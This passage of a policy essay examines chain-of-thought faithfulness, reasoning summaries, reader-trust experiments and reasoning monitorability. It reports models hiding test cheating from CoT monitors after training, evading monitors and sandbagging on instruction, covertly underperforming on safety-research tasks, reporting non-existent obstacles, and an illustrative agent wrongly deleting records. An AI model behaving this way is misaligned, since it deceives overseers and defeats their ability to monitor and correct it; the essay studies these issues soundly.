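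Outsiders can't run these tests on the raw reasoning of the leading hosted models, because the developers withhold it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on medical questions and found that a misleading hint led them to the wrong answer 74 to 85 percent of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in 51 percent of cases.

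A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compared models' answers to pairs of contradictory questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one place is further south than another, then yes again when the two places are swapped in the question, and justify each answer differently. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but still did it.

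Even so, the reasoning reveals far more than the answer does. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A keyword search is crude, because it also counts text that mentions a professor without attributing the answer to his opinion. But the gap is so wide that someone who reads only the answers will miss most of the influences they could find in the raw reasoning.

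### How a summary adds a second error

Most users of the large commercial services see at most a summary of the model's reasoning. A summary can be inaccurate even when the reasoning it describes is faithful, and it can't restore what the reasoning left out. Suppose a model's raw reasoning mentions the decisive influence on its answer in 70 cases out of 100, and the summariser keeps the mention in 80 percent of those. The reader will learn of the influence in 56 cases. If the summariser also sometimes invents reasons, the reader can't tell which ones it invented.

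Nobody outside the developers appears to have measured how often summaries leave out or distort something important. Asimov Addendum pointed out that outsiders lacked the tools to do so. The closest attempt is *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), whose researchers recovered some hidden reasoning and compared it with what customers had received. For Claude models, the hidden text was about five times as long as the summary. They used software to pick out suspicious pairs and then read them by hand, finding several kinds of distortion:

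- A model half remembered a value, and the summary gave it as definite, two sentences before the reasoning worked it out correctly.
- A model checked an answer it already had, and the summary described the check as an independent derivation.
- One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about formatting, and contained none of the mathematics.

The researchers looked for bad cases, so their examples show that these errors happen but not how common they are. The most worrying error for readers is the loss of doubt, because they might have checked a figure if they had known the model was unsure of it.

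A model may not summarise its own reasoning any better than a separate summariser would. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet played a game in which the player combines numbers to make 24. It tried many combinations, but when the researchers asked it to summarise them all, its summary included only a small part of them.

Developers could easily settle the matter because they have both the raw reasoning and the summaries. They could take a random sample of requests, plant hints in some, and publish how often the summary also mentions an influence that appears in the raw reasoning.

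### What happens when laypeople read the reasoning

Controlled experiments on readers are few, and most use explanations written for the reader rather than raw reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closest to testing what users of different services see. Kambhampati is the critic who complained about R1's "pseudo-English". The researchers gave people who had finished high school eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance examination, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

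There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer, one saw R1's raw reasoning, and one saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of that reasoning. The fourth read an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and the fifth read arguments on both sides.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | All judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
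| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness", but their figures for the raw text are more favourable. People who read it accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Worryingly, they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and reading pages of flawed reasoning apparently made them no more likely to reject one.

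The differences between the groups are also uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Chance could easily produce a seven-point gap like the one between the two-sided arguments and the answer alone. The gain of nearly 15 points on right answers from reading the raw text is less likely to be due to chance.

Participants found the raw reasoning the least helpful text for understanding how the model had reached its answer. They called it helpful 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the one-sided argument, which another model wrote afterwards without access to the real process. When people found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly, compared with 66.7 percent judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful. Confusing reasoning may therefore be a useful warning, which a summariser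 would remove by tidying up the text.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested whether seeing the reasoning makes people neglect their own knowledge. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI both saw a candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a personality rating, and the researchers told them that the AI couldn't see it. In every round, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision.

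| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when they knew something it didn't | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning deferred more to the AI, even when they knew that it lacked an important fact. The length of the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that shortening it, as summaries do, doesn't solve the problem. Participants read an edited version of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, so the result applies more to summaries than to raw text.

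The smaller gain from personal knowledge may partly come from a better start, though. The gain is the difference between the first 20 rounds and the next 20, and seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20. The effect was also modest, and the researchers generated the right answers from a formula, which real employers don't have.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first alone, then with the AI's answer, then with its explanation. Their accuracy rose when they saw the answer but not when they saw the explanation, though only the explanation made them more confident. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources that people could look up increased reliance on right answers by less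 than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a study in which people who saw each step of an AI's workflow became more critical and more overloaded, and performed no better.

At least one study found a contrary result. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, and their accuracy was 28.97 percent higher with the model's step-by-step explanations. But the researchers tested their own system on very few people, and this task may mostly require having the rule explained.

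### Programmers, doctors and tools for finding errors

The evidence on whether people with relevant training read more critically is thinner and more mixed. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, lines of code that state what must be true at a given point in a program. They judged correct assertions accurately 74 percent of the time and incorrect ones only 49 percent, with about equal confidence in both cases. The researchers also gave them plain-language explanations and concluded that AI assistance may not make code review more reliable.

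*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of experience, each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who received the model's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were right more often than those who received the diagnosis alone. The radiologists could compare each step with the scan, whereas the high school graduates in Palod's experiment could do little more than decide whether the argument sounded right. This is probably the most important difference between the two experiments, though the tasks and the texts differed too.

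Neither experiment used raw reasoning. Programmers who lost access to Gemini's raw reasoning said it had helped them fix their agents. Their accounts are specific enough to take seriously, but nobody seems to have tested the claim in a controlled experiment.

The raw text is hard to follow even for people who are used to it. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a chain of thought. The users complained that it was too long and repetitive, and four said they couldn't trace its conclusions back to its premises because the model kept revising earlier steps. Several relied on a web search or their own knowledge instead.

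Better presentation helps people find errors in reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people looked for errors in reasoning shown in one of four formats. Those who read ordinary text found 73.5 percent of the errors. Readers of an interactive text version found 80.6 percent, and readers of an interactive diagram found 85.6 percent and took about seven seconds less per answer. A raw chain of thought from a current model is much longer and messier than most experimental material, so the same kind of diagram might help more with real reasoning or become too tangled to use.

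Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool for such long texts. It splits the reasoning into steps, checks factual claims against web searches, tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and marks suspicious steps in red. It caught 80 percent of the faulty sentences in 13 chains of thought, compared with 66 percent for GPT-5 with a standard prompt. But only 31 percent of the sentences it flagged were wrong, so a user has to dismiss about two false alarms for each real error.

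One of the 16 people who tried the tool traced a mistake about baseball statistics to a line where the model had written "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as fact. A summary of the reasoning could easily have left out that doubt, and then nobody could have found where the error began. Users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but without a comparison group, their ratings don't show that they found more errors than they would have without it.

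### The general argument against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosure nearly always fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Anyone who tried to read every privacy policy, loan document and consent form would have little time for anything else, so ignoring them is sensible. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't think simpler wording solves this, because the subjects themselves are complicated. They argue that lawmakers keep passing such laws because disclosure costs the government almost nothing and few people oppose it.

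There is good evidence that people ignore standard documents. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked shoppers on the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Google's Kilpatrick similarly said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app.

Unlike a licence agreement, however, a chain of thought is about the reader's own question. People are more willing to read about themselves, and most patients were willing to read their doctors' notes when they could open them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is stronger on what happens after people have read a document. In Palod's experiment, people had a financial reason to read the reasoning carefully but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

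Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil set out the main defence of disclosure in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They studied American disclosure laws and concluded that a law can work even if most people never read what is disclosed. It needs some users to build the information into decisions they already make, and it needs companies to respond by changing what they do. Few shareholders read a company's accounts, but analysts and lenders do, and their decisions affect the share price everyone else pays. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report the toxic chemicals they release. Residents seldom study the figures, but journalists and campaigners publicised them, and some managers learned their own totals for the first time. Reported releases fell, though partly because of other regulation and changes in how firms counted.

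Researchers already act as intermediaries for AI reasoning. Young and Gema's team could test faithfulness on 27 sets of results only because companies had published the models, and anyone choosing between those models can use the findings without reading the chains of thought. Nobody can run the same tests on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. This is a better argument for giving researchers the raw text than for showing it to every user.

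The companies' response is less predictable. A restaurant that wants a better grade has to clean its kitchen, but a developer whose model's reasoning looks bad can either improve the model or train it to write better-looking reasoning, which is cheaper and leaves readers worse off. Fung, Graham and Weil recognise that companies may respond to disclosure by improving their figures instead of their conduct.

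### Who gains from which form

The evidence doesn't support showing most chatbot users raw reasoning or a summary to help them catch mistakes. Links to sources have worked better, and arguments against the answer may have too, though the result for those arguments is based on only 25 people. Chen, Deng and colleagues would give general users a complete but concise account in numbered steps, under a bold warning that the model may be wrong. The hiring experiment suggests that a neat account would make people trust the model more, and a warning would have to be unusually effective to offset that. Summaries are still useful for other purposes, such as showing someone that an agent has misunderstood a task before it has worked on it for an hour.

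Seeing the reasoning can help people more if they can check the steps, as doctors can with a scan, programmers with a log of what the agent did, and auditors with records of other cases. Raw text is more useful to them than a summary because it keeps the doubts and abandoned attempts, but they need software to navigate it. A lawyer for someone refused a loan would also have to test the model, since the hint experiments show that models often leave what decided an answer out of their reasoning.

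One experiment could settle most of the remaining questions. It would compare five groups of readers, who would see the answer alone, the answer with sources, a summary of the reasoning, the raw reasoning, or the raw reasoning with a tool for finding errors. Half of the participants would be professionals working in their own field, and the reasoning would come from a current model whose developer had agreed to release it. In some cases, the researchers would plant an improper influence on the model's answer and ask participants why the model had answered as it did. No experiment on readers has yet tested whether they can identify such an influence.

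Such a study would also have to be much larger. To detect a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 54 to 44 percent with reasonable confidence, researchers need about 390 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group, roughly four times as many as Palod and colleagues had. The share of wrong answers should also be realistic. If a model is right 900 times in 1,000, someone who accepts every answer is right 900 times. At the acceptance rates in Palod's experiment, people who read the raw reasoning would be right about 721 times and people who saw only the answer about 589 times, though readers of such an accurate model would probably be far more trusting. The more accurate a model is, the better its readers must be at picking out the few wrong answers for reading the reasoning to beat accepting every answer without reading it.

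## Whether showing the reasoning makes it less useful for safety

Even if most readers gain little from a model's raw reasoning, that alone is no reason to withhold it from people who want it. Developers have a stronger reason: they say that showing the text would ruin it as a way of catching models that misbehave. The argument has four steps:

1. Users see the raw reasoning.
2. Some of it is offensive, alarming or embarrassing, and people complain.
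3. The developer trains the model to write reasoning that draws fewer complaints.
4. The model behaves as badly as before, but its reasoning no longer reveals its intentions.

The last step follows from how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the reasoning and lowers the score whenever a coding model writes that it will fake a test result, the model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem honestly or by faking the result without mentioning it. If faking is easier, training may well teach the model to fake results without saying so.

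The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on monitorability declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, so that companies don't face outside pressure to "sanitize" it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that the company hid o1-preview's reasoning mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure, and secondarily to prevent distillation. OpenAI did not rank the two reasons in 2024, so outsiders have only Pachocki's word that distillation was secondary.

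### From complaints to training

The second and third steps have the least evidence. Some people dislike the reasoning they see, as Kambhampati did when he mocked R1's "pseudo-English". But the programmers who lost access to Gemini's raw reasoning wanted it back, even though it was messy, and DeepSeek kept showing R1's reasoning despite the mockery.

Developers sometimes train the reasoning of models that show it publicly. In *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, researchers reviewed what makers of open-weight models disclose about their training methods. Many do not say whether they train the reasoning text, but MiniMax says it did so for its M1 model. Complaints may not have been the cause, since a developer may want shorter or tidier reasoning for its own purposes. The researchers also thought that, overall, people could still understand the models' reasoning.

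A better test would compare two similar models, one with public reasoning and one without. The closest comparison is between Anthropic, which showed Claude's full reasoning in early 2025, and OpenAI, which hid its models' reasoning. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's test results, Claude models used to have much more control than OpenAI's over what they wrote while reasoning. More control is bad for safety because a monitor can put less trust in reasoning that a model can shape at will. The difference fits the developers' argument, but the commentary suggests another explanation, that Anthropic had accidentally trained on its models' reasoning.

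### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

The evidence for the fourth step is much better. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in 2025 by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes experiments on a reasoning model that was learning to write software. The model's programs had to pass automatic tests, and it sometimes found ways to pass them without solving the problem. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to detect this cheating. In the most systematic cases, GPT-4o caught 95 percent of it when it could read the reasoning and 60 percent when it could see only the model's actions.

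The researchers then based part of the model's score on GPT-4o's verdict on its reasoning. A little of this training made the model cheat less and solve more problems. After a lot of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

Baker's team penalised exactly the thoughts that revealed the cheating. Users who saw a model's reasoning would mostly complain about rude remarks, sudden changes of language or thirty pages on a simple puzzle. A developer that trained a model to be polite while reasoning might leave its admissions of cheating intact. But the developer could not easily be sure, because the sign of damage would be that those admissions stopped appearing.

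OpenAI later built a broader set of tests, described in its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of misbehaviour it flags by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the bad cases and clears 95 percent of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

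In December 2025, OpenAI used these tests and again found that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. It also found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other developers can now run the same tests on their own models.

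### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

OpenAI has a rule against showing graders the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule in some training runs for already released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

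An outside reviewer largely agreed. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, he estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused him. The evidence included experiments in which OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning and looked for changes. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than any of the accidental runs had.

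The remaining concern is partly about scale. The review points out that OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs are so large that even 0.015 percent of one would exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability breaks down. OpenAI left the size of the runs out of its post because it is commercially sensitive, so outsiders know that the accident affected a small part of the training, but not how much training that was.

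The incident is mildly reassuring about the fourth step, since a small amount of grading in real products did no detectable damage. But it raises doubts about developers' ability to keep their own rule, because OpenAI let graders see the reasoning in several successive models even though it has good reason to want that reasoning to stay readable.

### Hidden reasoning became harder to monitor anyway

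Hiding a model's reasoning from users does not guarantee that it stays useful for safety. OpenAI has never shown users the raw reasoning of its hosted models, yet in September 2026 it reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

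OpenAI also measures control, by telling a model to write its reasoning in a certain way and counting how often it complies. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI had tested 13 reasoning models from several companies and found that none complied more than 15.4 percent of the time. It called this good news, because a model that cannot follow such an instruction may also be unable to disguise its reasoning. For Astra the company ran more than 13,000 tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

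| Model | Share of cases in which the model followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks that the company's internal monitors missed. The researchers found no evidence that it could hide a message inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who then worked on monitoring at OpenAI, added that the monitors the company uses in practice check Astra's actions as well as its reasoning and still work reliably.

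Those tests involved a model under orders, but one finding comes from ordinary work. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when its task concerned AI safety, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes how they then gave it matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden marking criteria when they presented a task as safety research, and about 16 percent when they presented it as work on capabilities. The researchers had the raw reasoning, but in most of the original sessions it contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence of a strategy, and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but avoided refusing them openly.

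OpenAI argues that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a model can get fewer flags either by behaving better or by writing less that a monitor would flag. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 cases with one and 40 with the other, the second will appear to misbehave half as often. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* makes this objection to several of OpenAI's results. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

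According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on the chain of thought than it used to:

- Reasoning is now mixed up with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so the boundary around the unsupervised text is blurring.
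- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do much more without writing any reasoning at all.

None of these involves users' complaints, though the first is related to the developers' argument. OpenAI wanted to keep supervision away from the reasoning, but it is reaching the reasoning through the model's conversations with people and programs.

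Showing the reasoning could still do harm, since Astra might have become even harder to monitor if users had been reading its raw text and complaining about it. But the evidence weakens the case for hiding the text, because doing so disadvantages users and has not kept the reasoning easy to monitor, as it was meant to.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Some critics blamed Astra's design. A language model normally passes each token's activations through its layers once before writing the next token. With *recurrent depth*, it runs some of the layers several times first. For example, a 60-layer model that runs 20 of its layers four times gives each token 120 layers of computation (40 plus 4 × 20), and the extra computation does not appear in the text. Fortune (2026) reported that the method can greatly reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, which matters to customers who complain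 about cost.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains how to calculate a design's opaque serial depth, a measure that researchers at Google DeepMind had defined and that Redwood wants companies to report. In the example, the figure would roughly double. That would show that the model could use the extra depth to reason about something important, but not whether it did.

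The Information, a technology news site, reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 position paper on monitorability.

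OpenAI acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said that this was unintentional and that Astra was not thinking in a hidden layer (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Axios). Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. His opinion deserves weight because he led the 2025 paper and had no wish to excuse designs that hide reasoning.

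*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that OpenAI used only a little recurrent depth, but doubts that greater intelligence explains the whole decline. The fall was much larger than earlier models suggested, and it was concentrated in tests where a model's reasoning could count against it, such as those involving destructive actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that Astra was by far the best of OpenAI's models at solving problems without writing any reasoning. The commentary puts its limit at mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, while its general ability suggested a limit of five to nine minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra may have met some of the problems in training, and that it had too little time to finish testing Astra as an agent. Another possible cause of the decline is that newer training data contain many discussions of companies monitoring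 their models' reasoning.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how its training had changed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the researchers linked the loss of transparency to growing capability, but also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. If that summary is accurate, OpenAI now attributes more of the loss to design choices than it did in September. The researchers also found that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so they treat control as only an indirect sign of risk.

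If monitorability falls simply because models become more capable, neither secrecy nor disclosure will preserve it, but if design and cost-cutting are partly responsible, developers can make different choices. The Frontier Model Forum already asks them, in its brief, to prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". This norm also applies only "all else equal", so a developer that adds a little recurrent depth to cut costs can still claim to follow it.

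### Whether summaries or a promise would help

The second step of the developers' argument doesn't hold when users see a summary. If users complain about the summary, the developer can retrain the summariser without changing the model that does the reasoning. This is a better defence of summaries than the claim that they inform people well. But a summary doesn't protect the reasoning from the other pressures Pachocki describes.

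Giving raw reasoning to a small number of professionals should not create this training pressure either. A hospital investigating a wrong diagnosis or an auditor reviewing an agent's mistakes wants the model's doubts and false starts left in, and has no reason to ask for tidier reasoning. The training-pressure argument therefore counts against showing raw reasoning to the general public, but it gives developers little reason to refuse it to people who need it for an investigation.

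Alternatively, a developer could show the raw text to everyone and promise never to train on it, which would break the third step. OpenAI already has such a rule for its own purposes, but the accidental grading shows that for a promise to be reliable, someone outside the company would have to confirm that no program that awards scores receives the reasoning. An auditor could mostly check this from the training code and records, without reading many chains of thought or seeing a secret design.

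The promise would also need careful wording. If it covered only direct grading of the reasoning, a developer could keep it while training heavily on the messages a model writes between steps. If it banned all training that touches the text, it might rule out useful safety methods such as *process supervision*, in which graders score the steps of a model's work instead of only the result. The Frontier Model Forum's brief accepts that future research may show process supervision to be the better approach even though it reduces monitorability.

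This kind of promise depends on outsiders being able to check it and staff being able to talk to them. In autumn 2026, the relationship between OpenAI's safety staff and outside researchers became the subject of a public dispute.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on the 2025 position paper, which Korbak and Balesni led before joining the company. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, carried in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Greenblatt had drafted a proposal during the summer that companies avoid designs with longer unwritten reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and, by August, had written a similar one with colleagues. He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed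 company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Greenblatt was helping METR read the logs.

OpenAI opened a leak investigation after The Information's story on Astra. Its security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the three researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

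| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | OpenAI told Korbak it was how he communicated with METR, Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email | All three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information |
| Connection with safety concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe that their safety work was the real reason | None; the company encourages such debate |
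| Explanation | Nobody gave them one in writing | The company generally keeps employment matters private |
| Disappearing messages on Signal | Korbak calls them a basic security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Wang's access to the email | She had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and opened one sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

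Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said their investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published. They did not say what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good grounds for dismissing people who also raise inconvenient concerns, but it can use a confidentiality rule to remove them.

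The two sides disagree less about monitoring than their dispute suggests. The researchers' letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI replied that it agreed monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. He also fears that OpenAI will use the dismissals as a pretext for pulling back from METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

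Anthropic offers outsiders more access but leaves the same gap. It agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, and told its employees they could share information except in categories such as model architecture. METR could therefore read Claude's reasoning without necessarily learning how much reasoning Claude's design lets it do without writing it down.

### If the reasoning moves into activations

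If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors will have to read the models' activations. Researchers can already do a simple version of this by recording a model's activations when they know it is being honest and when they know it is not, then training a small program to tell the two apart. Pachocki hopes to go further, with monitors that learn from both the text and the model's internals. In the Astra system card, OpenAI listed activation monitoring among the alternatives it was studying and admitted "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts would preserve monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum concluded in January 2026 that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could not yet replace the chain of thought.

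Before activation monitoring could replace reading the reasoning text, it would have to catch as much misbehaviour. Researchers can compare the two methods using OpenAI's published tests, by giving both kinds of monitor the same cases and multiplying the same two rates. Those tests work because the researchers know which cases are bad. Nobody knows for certain why Astra did poorly on safety tasks, so researchers can't check a tool's findings there against a known answer.

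Training could also make the method unreliable. If a developer rewarded a model whenever an activation monitor flagged nothing, the model could learn to produce activations that the monitor doesn't flag, just as the model in Baker's experiment learned to write reasoning that GPT-4o didn't flag. A rule against training on the monitor's output would be as necessary for activations as it is for text, but outsiders would find compliance harder to check because they would need access to the model itself.

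Reading a model's activations would not settle what users should see either. Users could read only a translation made by the developer's own tool. If they doubted it, they would have no original to compare it against, just as customers who doubt a reasoning summary have none today.

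## Ways of dividing the decision among several bodies

No single body has to settle everything about a model's reasoning, because the question breaks into five decisions:

- whether the reasoning must be readable
- whether anyone keeps it, and for how long
- who may read it
- in what form they get it
- who checks that a summary is accurate

An invented case shows why these need separate answers. A furniture maker with nine employees pays a software company for a coding agent built on one of the large hosted models. The owner asks the agent to remove duplicates from her customer database. It treats customers who share an address as duplicates, deletes 1,900 of 6,200 records and reports that it has finished. Its raw reasoning contains the sentence "There's probably a nightly backup, so deleting is safe." The reasoning summary contains only "Confirmed that deletion was safe." There is no backup,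 and when a customer rings about a warranty twelve days later, the owner can't find his record.

The agent's log of commands shows which records it deleted, but not that it guessed about the backup. That guess matters when the owner, the software company and the developer argue over who should pay.

### Which body suits each decision

A rule on readability has to bind competing developers at the same time, because a developer that keeps a slower, readable design on its own may lose customers to the others. Legislators or a regulator would therefore have to set it. They don't know what developers give up to keep reasoning readable, so they could begin by requiring developers to report changes in monitorability, without regulating how models are designed. The furniture maker can't influence this decision, and if the agent had written nothing readable, she would have found out only when she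 needed the text.

A regulator is also best placed to set the minimum time that companies must keep the text, because the text may embarrass them. That time should depend on how long the harm takes to surface. The furniture maker noticed after 12 days, so the six months that the EU's AI Act sets for event logs would be plenty. A rejected borrower who comes to suspect discrimination may need much longer, and Regulation B already makes American lenders keep records of most consumer applications for 25 months.

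Deciding who may read a model's reasoning requires more than one body. A law can list who qualifies for access and what triggers release, and the developer can answer ordinary requests. An independent body has to hear appeals, as the workplace safety agency OSHA does when a chemical firm refuses to name an ingredient.

The developer is usually the best judge of how to present the reasoning to the general public, because it knows what its model tends to write. The deployer knows its own users and can shorten the text further. Neither should choose the form for an investigator, because they might cut passages that are evidence.

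An outside evaluator with access to both the model's reasoning and the summaries should check the summaries. The developer could do this for less money, but readers would have to trust its results. The evaluator could publish a figure without publishing any reasoning, for instance that 60 of 1,000 sampled summaries, including the furniture maker's, stated as fact something the model had only guessed.

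### Sorting readers into tiers

The most detailed plan for dividing access comes from Chen, Deng and colleagues, who sort readers into three groups.

Academic researchers would get the full raw reasoning and the model's confidence scores. In return, they would go through an ethics review for sensitive subjects, remove personal information and sign an agreement not to redistribute or sell the text.

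Businesses would buy a licence to see the model's reasoning. Its price would rise with the size of the company, the number of requests and the risk of the use, so a licence for a customer-facing tool would cost more. The licence would forbid using the reasoning text to reverse-engineer the model or spy on competitors. Outside auditors would check compliance, and developers would limit the rate of requests and watermark the text to trace leaks. A business that broke the terms could be fined up to twice its licence fee and permanently lose access.

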